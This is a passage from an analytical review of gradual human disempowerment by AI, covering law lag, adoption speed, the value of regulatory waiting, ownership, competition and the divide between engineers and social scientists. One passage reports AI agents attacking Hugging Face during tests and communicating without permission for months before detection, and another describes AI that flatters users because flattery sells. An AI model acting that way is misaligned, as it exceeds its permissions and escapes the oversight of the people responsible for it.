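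Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, is the best-known critic of the "law lag", the idea that law trails behind technology. Scholars in her field hold that law helps to make technology and does not simply follow it. Jasanoff's *Making Order* (2007) describes how health care, insurance, finance and other institutions depend on constant collaboration between law and science. The University of Oxford's notice for the *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* says that the picture of law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" the relationship. For example, rules on copyright, personal data and exports shaped the AI industry long before parliaments debated AI laws.

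Jasanoff's book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) has been read in two ways. You On AI's *The Law-Lag Narrative*, an online guide and only a secondary source, reads it as warning that the story that law lags behind technology makes governance look illegitimate. BioEdge's *'The Ethics of Invention'*, a review, reads it as arguing that political oversight has failed to keep pace with applied science. Both readings can be right, since oversight can fail in practice without failure being inevitable.

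Defenders of the slowness argument can accept this and still say that AI is moving too fast for existing institutions. European specialists disagreed about this in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert views on the future of AI policy. One said the claim that regulation lags behind technology was an old argument and "not universally true". Another pointed out that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, took several years to draft and that many people still thought it came too early. The same law can look too slow to one person and too hasty to another, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

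### How quickly people lose influence

A new model affects people's influence only when somebody uses it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws change to make full use of it. Each stage has its own speed limits, so rapid advances in capability need not have rapid effects.

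Their example of the last stage is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost. If institutions are slow to regulate AI because they are slow to do anything, many will also be slow to adopt it, which gives people more time.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the wider dispute, gives the main reason to expect fast adoption. People had to reorganise around past technologies, but an advanced AI system might adapt itself to a company, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. In that case, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on adoption lie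 outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI system that could do a surgeon's job would still need a licence, an insurer and a hospital willing to use it.

Current evidence does not settle the matter. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests few barriers to adoption remain. The review also reports no visible effect on the whole economy, which could mean adoption is slow, or that firms are still in the costly early phase of reorganising before productivity rises.

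AI probably spreads at different speeds in the three areas where people may lose influence. Governments and large companies have procedures that delay its adoption, but individuals can ask a chatbot about an election without anyone's approval. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and the harmful effects of chatbot flattery surprised most observers. Their argument that AI spreads slowly is therefore strongest for jobs and weakest for culture.

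Slow diffusion also helps institutions only if they use the time. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, and Liu's warehouse shows how a slow change can go unnoticed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to invest heavily in resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and warn that the alternative is harsher and less effective measures later.

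### What waiting is worth

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that a widening gap between law and technology is often a reason to wait. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that can build a factory this year or next has a valuable choice, because it may learn more in the meantime. A regulator that delays a new law keeps the same kind of option.

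An invented example shows when he is right. A parliament thinks AI is equally likely to do serious harm or very little harm to people's bargaining power. A permanent law would bring a net benefit of 60 units if the harm is serious and a net loss of 40 if it is not. If the harm is serious, each year of delay normally reduces the benefit by 10 units.

| What the parliament does | Serious harm | Little harm | Average |
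|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a permanent law now | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| Waits a year, learns which case is true, then decides | +50 | 0 | +25 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then passes the law | +50 | −40 | +5 |
| Waits a year and learns, but most of the harm is now permanent | +15 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Passes a law for one year, learns, then renews it or lets it expire | +60 | −10 | +25 |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent law immediately only if the parliament learns something and a later law would still do enough good. In this example, a year's delay would have to destroy more than 40 of the 60 units before the parliament should act at once. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on how reversible the harm is, and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss of influence is effectively irreversible matters more to it than any claim about the speed of AI. They support that claim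 by reasoning about how systems reinforce one another, since nobody has yet observed the whole process.

Rinehart expects critics to say that waiting is too dangerous. He replies that governments already have tools, including more than 500 AI-related federal regulations, standards and other documents, consumer protection law and many discrimination cases. He also thinks that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But most of these tools apply when someone has deceived, injured or discriminated against another person, and gradual disempowerment may happen without a wrongdoer. Detection is also difficult if, as Bengio and colleagues say, AI companies hold much of the evidence. For waiting to be useful, a parliament would first have to require the companies to share that evidence.

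The last row of the table suggests a compromise that Marchant considered. A temporary law lets legislators act early and correct themselves later. But legislators often renew such laws without careful review, which makes them permanent.

### Whether designers are faster

Designers can release changes faster than parliaments can pass laws, but they also have to notice a problem, understand it and find a change that works. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal security tests. According to War on the Rocks, signs that the agents were communicating without permission had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but the company did not understand their significance until a security alert in July. Two months is still much faster than passing a law. But outside investigators started only after OpenAI had found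 the problem, and they relied on the data it gave them. The public therefore depended on the company to find the problem quickly and to disclose it.

A quick technical fix may also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that tests before release often fail to predict what happens in use. If designers can't reliably stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, they may not be able to reliably stop it from weakening its users' judgement, which is harder to measure.

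Designers also need a reason to use their speed to prevent disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues compare the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which set out how each company plans to manage severe risks. The frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control over AI. None lists a gradual loss of people's economic or political influence among the risks it covers.

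*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes building fixed tests into AI development. The tests would block a model's release if it failed a safety requirement, and no manager could override them. The paper describes AI as exponential and oversight as linear, but gives no measurements of either in its opening argument. It also says that developers bypass voluntary rules when they are rushing to meet a release date. That is an awkward premise for a technical remedy, because a company that can install the tests can also remove them. Somebody outside the company would have to make them compulsory.

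Institutions can sometimes prepare a fast response in advance. Liu recommends standard reports on where companies deploy robots, and funds that start paying automatically when the reports show that workers are losing out. Parliament would be slow to agree on the rule, but payments would then start as soon as the data showed losses. Such a rule can respond only to harms that its drafters foresaw.

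Some of the slowness is also deliberate. One of the European experts said that democratic decisions take time because every group in society has to have its say. A government that skipped this step to keep pace with AI would reduce the public influence it was trying to protect.

### When institutions stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is another reason to expect delay, because legislators may no longer want to respond once the state doesn't need people's work and taxes. A parliament that waits a year may therefore have less chance of acting later. In the invented example, waiting and learning is worth 25 units if the parliament is certain to be able to act a year later. If the chance of that is below 40 percent, waiting is worth less than 10 units, and the parliament should pass the permanent law now.

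Engineers can use this as a reason to distrust institutions, but it is also a reason to reform them quickly. If governments will lose their interest in people, the time to pass a tax, a right to strike or a rule on ownership is before that happens. Technical remedies face the same deadline, because an AI company that no longer needs ordinary customers has little reason to preserve their skills.

*Why do we need social singularity?* gives a reason to doubt that institutions would weaken so smoothly. People who lose work or autonomy may organise against AI and those who profit from it, unless governments share the gains or protect some jobs. Protests are still too small to stop AI spreading, but they could grow and give legislators a new reason to act even as their older reasons fade. This would happen most easily if people lost their jobs suddenly and visibly. If they lost tasks, pay and bargaining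 power gradually, they might organise too late to pose a threat.

Another reply is that institutions may have been weak before AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues hold that societies are now fairly well aligned with what people want and expect AI to weaken that alignment. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared Americans' opinions with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Ordinary citizens generally lost when economic elites or organised interests disagreed with them. Critics have pointed out that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on most of the questions, so ordinary citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Even so, the study describes a government that responded to some groups more than others long before modern AI.

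Weak institutions may be part of the reason AI spreads quickly, since no effective body sets the terms of its use. If so, a better assistant would leave that weakness in place. This would support the critics of technical fixes, but it would also make institutional remedies harder, since they must rely on the same weak bodies. It would also be compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' account, because weak institutions could let AI spread and AI could then weaken them further. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare governments that were equally responsive before AI arrived but adopted it at different speeds.

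## Whether the root cause is technical or political-economic

If weak institutions let AI spread and AI then weakens them further, it is hard to say which is the cause. One test is to imagine removing only one suspected cause. If people would still lose influence, the cause must lie at least partly elsewhere. Engineers tend to suspect AI systems that do things nobody asked for, while many social scientists suspect the distribution of ownership and power.

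### A bookkeeping company that replaces its staff

A hypothetical company does the accounts for small businesses. Its 200 employees cost 50,000 a year each, or 10 million in total. Other costs are 2 million, customers pay 13 million, and the owner makes a profit of 1 million. AI then becomes able to do most of the work. The company's rivals adopt it and cut their prices until customers pay 8 million for the same service. The owner keeps 20 employees, who cost 1 million, and rents AI for 2 million. With other costs unchanged, her profit rises to 3 million.

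The employees as a group have lost 9 million a year. Customers gain 5 million of that through lower prices, and the AI supplier and the owner gain 2 million each. The owner could not have kept everyone for long, because her old costs of 12 million would have left her with a loss of 4 million a year at the new price.

### If every AI did exactly what its owner wanted

Even if the AI in this story were perfectly obedient, never deceived the owner, made no serious mistakes and had no goals of its own, 180 people would still have lost their jobs. The owner may regret that, but she got the cheap and accurate bookkeeping she asked for, and engineers would have no fault to repair. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies can likewise drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper,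 also treats this as a major problem in worlds that have survived the other dangers of AI, and finds no good solution among the existing proposals.

If AI replaced workers in every industry, most people would lose their main source of income and their power to withhold work. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output.

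It is less clear that owners of capital would lose influence too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, argues that when wages vanish, income goes instead to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could copy the systems so cheaply that those wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than half. The notes therefore predict that power will concentrate in a few people. They also call it unclear why the few dozen people in charge of the leading AI companies and countries, all with honest and superhumanly capable advisers, would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves.

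In his February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit responds by asking whose wishes the AI would follow. He doubts that it would be a personal representative that somebody runs in a garage. He thinks powerful companies and governments will probably make the most capable systems, and that by then weaker AI will have changed how those organisations work and what they want.

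*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes AI that is loyal to its user from AI that is loyal to its developer. Loyalty to developers would give them extreme power. For example, the owner of the bookkeeping company only rents her AI, and if it serves its supplier first, the supplier can raise the fee by up to 3 million before she would be better off closing. Loyalty to users might bring something like anarchy, because present laws and customs partly rely on people not being clever enough to exploit every gap in them.

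### If everybody owned a share

Now suppose that AI is as unreliable as it is today, but every citizen owns an equal share of every company, including the AI supplier, and nobody can sell their share. Strong laws protect the shares and the right to vote. The bookkeeping company still replaces its staff, since its rivals do, but the 9 million stays with the population as dividends and lower prices. The former bookkeepers are still worse off at first, because they lose their salaries and get back only an equal share of the gain. As other industries automate, the dividends grow.

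Shared ownership does much less if only the employees own the company. They would have to choose between losing 4 million a year and voting to replace themselves. Automation would leave each of the 200 with a dividend of 15,000, down from a salary of 50,000 and a 5,000 share of the profit. Most of the gain would go to customers and the AI supplier, and the employees have no stake in either.

Under the broader arrangement, people would keep an income and a vote, but they would have no labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than ever while a growing part of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. Shares are also worth little if AI does not do what the shareholders want. Foreign competition would also remain, since a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that does not.

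| | Every AI does what its owner wants | Ownership is widely shared and law is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Do the former employees have an income? | Only if somebody decides to pay them | Yes, from dividends |
| Can they still strike? | No | No |
| Who controls the AI? | The owner or the supplier | Citizens, as far as the AI obeys |
| What could still push people out? | Competition and concentrated wealth | Faulty AI and foreign competition |
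| Do people lose influence? | Most do, and owners may not | Probably less, but the arrangement may not last |

### Four accounts of the cause

Some people think misaligned AI is the root cause. They argue that a company's owner can lose influence along with her staff only if the AI running the company at some point acts against her wishes, which is an ordinary alignment failure, however slowly it happens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to this view. It guesses that scenarios in which everybody loses power even though engineers have solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two dangers, with one distinct case, in which AI serves people's interests poorly without seeking power.

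Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer approves of, the bookkeeping company is an example of aligned AI taking influence away from people. If it means that an AI acts on what humanity would want after careful reflection, aligned AI would protect people's influence, but only because the definition assumes an answer to the political question of whose wishes count and how to combine them. Engineers would have to settle that question before they could build such a system.

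The notes also describe a scenario meant as the strongest case against their own view. It has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the models for sale. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell it, and people who insist on truthful AI slowly lose ground. The AI in this scenario is misaligned because misaligned AI sells, so removing the technical fault would mean changing what companies gain from it.

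Critics of corporate power see ownership as the root cause. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that companies gain power over work and public services by pushing AI into them, whether or not the technology works as promised. Its proposed remedies include organising workers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a longer history to argue that new machines have made most people richer only when the machines created new tasks for workers and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. In the first decades of British industrialisation, factory owners grew rich while wages hardly rose and working days grew longer.

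Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reaches a related conclusion in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argues that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the problem of making reactors and bombs do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He thinks alignment appeals to AI companies partly because it lets them present AI, rather than themselves, as the thing to fear. That may explain why they favour the idea, but it does not show that the idea is wrong.

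The bookkeeping company's owner, however, automated because her rivals had, not because she was powerful, and a board of 200 employees or a minister would have faced the same price. The third account therefore treats competition as the root cause. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that people may be free for a time to make uncompetitive choices, but that economic and military rivalry limits what can last on a large scale. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that deal mainly with one another because it is faster, until no company in the web has any reason to protect human well-being. Critch put the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result at 50 percent, a personal estimate with no calculation behind it that others could check.

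Competition also explains why developers take risks with other people's lives. The FAR.AI talk gives the example of somebody who can earn a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, this means 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million. The talk adds that better alignment can make this worse for a while, because developers won't deploy an obviously useless AI. One that usually does what people want is worth a great deal to whoever deploys it first, even if nobody understands it or can fully trust it.

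Both thought experiments left competition in place and people exposed to it, which is a good reason to take this account seriously. Its weak point is the assumption that the rivals cannot agree. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that there are few leading companies and fewer leading states, that governments can regulate companies, and that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation. This argument is more convincing for a handful of AI developers than for the thousands of bookkeeping companies that buy from them, although a national law could bind those companies too.

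Kulveit and colleagues take the fourth position, that only the whole system can be aligned. They accept that ownership, competition and faulty AI all matter, but think each can make the others worse, so fixing one is not enough.

### When the state takes over the burden

Their main evidence for this position is the argument that fixing a problem in one part of society can shift the burden to another. Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose the government taxes the bookkeeping company and its AI supplier and pays the former employees an allowance. This protects their income for now, but they used to pay taxes that the government needed, and now they depend on payments that it can cut. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the state has gained economic power over its citizens as well as losing its need for them. The allowance therefore makes people more dependent on the state just when it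 has less reason to treat them well.

Other remedies can move the burden in the same way. A government that protects people from manipulative AI has to decide which messages are acceptable, which gives it more power over what citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government makes policy more sensitive to whatever AI has done to public opinion. In the February 2025 essay, Kulveit compares conversations about these problems to a shell game in which the difficult part is always under another cup. Economists tell him that the state will redistribute, and people worried about the state tell him that culture and democratic institutions will hold it in check. He says alignment researchers do the same when they reply that future aligned AI will solve the problem, because that leaves open who will control the AI.

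*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explains why the state might fail at its new task. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of rentier states to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine extend the argument to companies, which also invest in people largely because people produce their income. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring no more juniors, then dismissing experienced staff and finally replacing managers. In the bookkeeping company, the first sign might be a year without trainees, which harms no current employee and so gives nobody a reason to protest.

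Defenders of institutional remedies answer that great oil wealth has not affected every country in the same way. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has kept both. They conclude that institutions have to be strong before the money arrives. However, Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their government never stopped needing them.

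Pensioners are another example. Most do no paid work and depend on payments from the state, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. But workers would also defend pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and there would be no such workers if nobody worked.

The most practical answer is to give people wealth of their own, through shares, public wealth funds or union agreements, so that a government would have to confiscate it rather than simply reduce a payment. This makes the state's power easier to resist, but property also depends on courts and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who argues that ownership may not preserve power during rapid growth. English landowners held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

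The argument about shifted burdens would be too strong if it meant that no safeguard could ever help another, since every constitution relies on courts, voters and officials to check one another. The argument depends on whether the safeguards would fail together. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 20 percent chance of failing people, and people lose their influence for good only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing everything is 0.8 percent. If a single cause makes all three fail at once, it is 20 percent. Kulveit and colleagues think the falling need for human work and thought is such a cause. They describe how it could act on each system but do not measure how strongly, and their case for treating the whole system at once depends on the strength of that effect.

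### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people would probably respond to a slow loss of power, because they would have time to understand it and, if everybody were losing power, everybody would have a reason to act. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better in their interest. This second argument depends on what one values. Somebody who cares only about results may accept it, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks people should govern themselves even when they do it badly.

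*Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds up the decline and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. People act on their beliefs about a technology, which can change events before the technology does anything. Just as a bank can fail because its customers think it will, a society that expects AI to take over may ban it, strike against it or divide into hostile camps. The paper calls it a "social singularity" when reactions to an expected breakthrough in AI become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

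In the bookkeeping story, the accountants' association might persuade parliament to require a licensed person to sign every set of accounts. The rivals could then not cut their staff to 20 either, and the price would not fall as far. The paper points out that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier displaced workers, and that American film and television writers struck over AI in 2023. It also predicts that countries will diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of social protection, may soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese government can control both the companies and the public discussion. The single "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems less likely if governments respond so differently.

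The critique weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but it does less to show that people would keep their influence. Its historical cases include the Luddites and the labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and it concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. It also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-run police to predict and prevent such unrest. The critique notes this assumption but doesn't show why it is wrong. It presents its mechanisms as widening the range of possible futures, not as a predictive model.

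### From the cause to the remedy

Identifying the root cause would not by itself settle which remedy to choose. Glasses, for example, correct short-sightedness without changing the eye that causes it. People who study disempowerment already recommend remedies that differ in kind from the causes they identify. Drago and Laine blame incentives, but they recommend technical as well as political measures, namely ways to defend against AI catastrophes without central control, AI tools that ordinary people can own, and stronger democratic institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power of owners, but one of their policy aims is for engineers to build machines that make workers more useful. Someone who blames misaligned AI could likewise call for a law requiring companies to test it.

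One reader objected to Casper's essay using the example of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Some people have to invent secure laboratory equipment and make it cheap, others have to persuade laboratories to use it, and others may argue against doing the research at all. The reader argued that inventing the equipment is worthwhile even if some laboratories don't use it. Casper agreed that alignment methods should exist, but complained that the leading AI companies give them more attention than they deserve, and that progress in alignment also speeds up AI and makes it easier to misuse.

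The cause does help predict how long a remedy will last. Glasses keep working because the eye does not adapt to counteract them, whereas companies under competitive pressure look for ways around anything that costs them money. The bookkeeping company would need another 4 million a year to keep all its staff at the new price. A better tool could cover the gap if it let the same staff do 50% more work and enough customers wanted that work, which would raise revenue from 8 million to 12 million before the cost of the tool. A subsidy could cover it for as long as a government was willing to pay. A rule binding every competitor would keep the price from falling so far, but customers would pay more, and the rule would need a parliament able to resist pressure from both them and the AI suppliers.

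## Why engineers and social scientists choose different remedies

People who agree on the cause of disempowerment can still recommend different remedies. Engineers and social scientists differ in what they studied, who pays them and what they can change, and these differences suggest four explanations for their choices.

Training may teach people to see problems in a certain way. An engineering course rewards students for turning a vague difficulty into a question with a measurable answer, while a law or sociology course rewards them for asking who decides and who gains. Alternatively, people who dislike politics may choose engineering in the first place, and the course may merely confirm their views. Or engineers may propose changes to AI because they can make them, and lawyers may propose rules because they know how to write them. Employers and funders may also reward some answers more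 than others.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training | Students' views change during their studies, and differently in different subjects |
| Choice of field | Students of different subjects already disagree when they arrive |
| The lever within reach | People look to others for a remedy when they cannot supply it themselves |
| Rewards | The same person gives different answers to different audiences or employers |

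### How engineering students change

For *Trained to Disengage?*, the sociologist Erin Cech (2010) surveyed 245 students online every year for four years after they entered engineering in 2003 at four American institutions: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. In their first and third years, she asked them to rate how important three things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55, and for understanding the consequences of technology from 4.39 to 3.94. Their rating for professional and ethical responsibilities changed little, from 4.31 to 4.19. By the fourth year they also cared a little less about improving society and helping people in need than when they arrived.

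The students also rated how much their programmes valued each of eight items, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the third year, foundations in maths and science scored 3.76, while the policy implications of engineering scored lowest, at 2.68. If the students' impressions were right, their programmes gave the least weight to the subject closest to institutional remedies.

Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), a later analysis that followed 326 students until 18 months after graduation, attributes this to three beliefs common among engineers: that social and cultural concerns are irrelevant to "real" engineering, that technical and social work are separate and the social kind is worth less, and that people succeed through talent, training and effort and fail for lack of them. Someone who holds the third belief will probably think a worker displaced by AI needs new skills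 or a better tool, and pay less attention to the worker's bargaining power. Cech told IEEE Spectrum (*Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*) that a single separate ethics course may be part of the problem, because it keeps ethics apart from what some people see as the real content of the degree.

Cech concludes that the programmes caused the decline. Students who saw little emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year tended to lose more interest later, but the link is weak. Together with a student's sex and university, the programme's emphasis explained about 4 percent of the differences in how students' career views changed, and about 6 percent of the differences in how their personal values changed.

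Cech also found that students who thought their programme's emphasis on these subjects had declined ended up with stronger social concerns than others. She suggests that they noticed the neglect and resisted it. That is plausible, but it complicates the causal claim, because students' values may also affect how they rate their programme's emphasis, and this could explain part of the link.

She did not survey students of other subjects. If history students' interest had fallen just as far, worries about jobs or growing older would explain the change better than engineering courses. Her 2010 sample also leaves out students who dropped engineering. Some of them may have left because they cared more about social questions than their classmates did, which would mean that people sort themselves by their views even after choosing a field.

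The 2014 analysis by Cech compared students at the other three institutions with those at MIT on four beliefs, controlling for sex, ethnicity and family income. The only statistically significant difference of the twelve was that Smith students rated professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT students did. This comparison also can't show whether four very different colleges teach engineers much the same outlook or similar people choose engineering everywhere.

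Citing historical research, Cech notes that French engineers are deeply involved in the state bureaucracy and that German engineers often join public debates about the long-term effects of technology, while American engineers are often absent from such debates. Engineers learn much the same mathematics and physics in all three countries, so technical knowledge alone cannot explain why Americans are less involved in politics. Their careers and employers may matter more, although engineering schools also differ between countries.

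None of this research measured which remedies students preferred. Someone who has lost interest in how people use machines might still want a law to regulate those machines.

### Two communities of AI researchers

AI research has a related divide between safety, which is largely about keeping capable systems under control, and ethics, which is largely about present harms such as discrimination and who is responsible for them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a common stereotype that safety researchers see the root of the problem as technical and ethics researchers see it as social. According to the paper, the stereotype is misleading, but the two communities do have different origins. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control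 theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and now consists largely of people who want to prevent human extinction.

Bristow and colleagues also point out that ethics researchers tend to see the problem as social, which should make it harder for developers to solve, yet believe developers have a great deal of power over what AI does to society. Safety researchers see the problem as technical but doubt that developers can do much about it, because competition between companies and countries limits what each can choose. This is puzzling because, if each profession simply recommended the tools it knew best, one would expect safety researchers to have more confidence in developers.

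The two groups may also prefer different remedies because they fear different things. Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI one of the two groups' deepest disagreements. Someone who expects such AI soon has a reason to work on controlling it, whatever they studied.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then classified each author by their papers and looked at who wrote with whom.

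Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same group, either safety or ethics. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 90.7 percent.

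However, the method exaggerates the separation. Two people whose only papers are the same two safety papers both count as safety researchers because of those papers, so their collaboration could never count as a link between the groups. Also, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The data come from AI conferences, so they provide little evidence about lawyers and economists who publish in their own journals.

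All four explanations would predict this pattern. People might write with colleagues who share their training, their reasons for choosing the field, their tools, or their funders. Whatever caused the divide, this separation may help it last, because a researcher who never works with the other group is less likely to have a colleague who can explain why a preferred remedy would fail.

Roytburg and Miller describe complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers say that work on distant catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers say that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into instructions for building a model. The engineers' complaint supports the idea that people favour remedies they can carry out themselves, since they judge a recommendation weak if a developer cannot implement it in code, even though a legislator or a union might be able to use it.

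### What experts say about responsibility

AI experts are less divided when researchers ask them who should deal with the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel rated 24 risks over three rounds. The five it considered most severe included competition between developers or states and the centralisation of power, both close to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues.

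The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. They saw a chance of more than 10 percent that centralised power would do catastrophic harm by 2030, even if organisations took practical steps to reduce the risks, and they said the same about inequality and unemployment. On the study's scale, catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

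Saeri and colleagues define responsibility partly as the ability to act, so their question prompted experts to name whoever could act. The panel named both developers and governments. But Saeri and colleagues report only aggregate answers, so their results cannot show whether the engineers on the panel blamed governments while the lawyers blamed developers.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 American AI experts and more than 5,000 other adults the same questions. Nearly three quarters of the experts expected AI to improve the way people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with fewer than a quarter of the public. Yet more than half of each group worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much. People with technical careers apparently have greater hopes for the technology but no general dislike of rules.

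A better test would put one list of remedies to engineers, economists and lawyers, without attracting only people with strong opinions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults on whether AI systems could have experiences, and its emails to the AI researchers said only that the survey concerned AI. Still, only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation ended up in the sample. A similar response to a survey about remedies would leave doubt about whether the respondents were typical.

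### One physicist and two audiences

Alvin Weinberg's case is a rarer kind of evidence because he addressed both engineers and social scientists while his training stayed the same. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, studied his letters, speeches and essays and found that he was most optimistic when speaking to graduating engineers, and "tentative and conciliatory" when addressing scholars of the social sciences and humanities.

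In June 1973, Weinberg told graduates of the Stevens Institute of Technology that politics runs on a four-year cycle, while technology works over a much longer span. He encouraged them to use their skills to overcome short-sightedness. His complaint that politicians think too short-term is nearly the reverse of the pacing problem, the modern complaint that they act too slowly. A few years later, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accused him of a simplistic faith in scientific solutions to problems such as poverty. He answered that he had no "grand social philosophy".

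The contrast fits the idea that audiences reward certain answers. Differences in training cannot explain it, because the same man gave both answers. But his tone changed more than his opinion, and he still insisted to the sociologists that social fixes had gone wrong more often than technological ones.

Weinberg's letters also show how training or habit can shape a diagnosis. In August 1965 a violent arrest led to a week of riots in Watts, a mainly black district of Los Angeles. Two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to a science adviser of President Johnson that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and suggested air-conditioning slum homes to give deeper social changes time to work. He later put the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 homes, or roughly $270 each. He admitted that the idea might sound cynical, but still called personal discomfort one of the roots of the trouble.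 Of the possible causes, it was the one an engineer could remove most cheaply.

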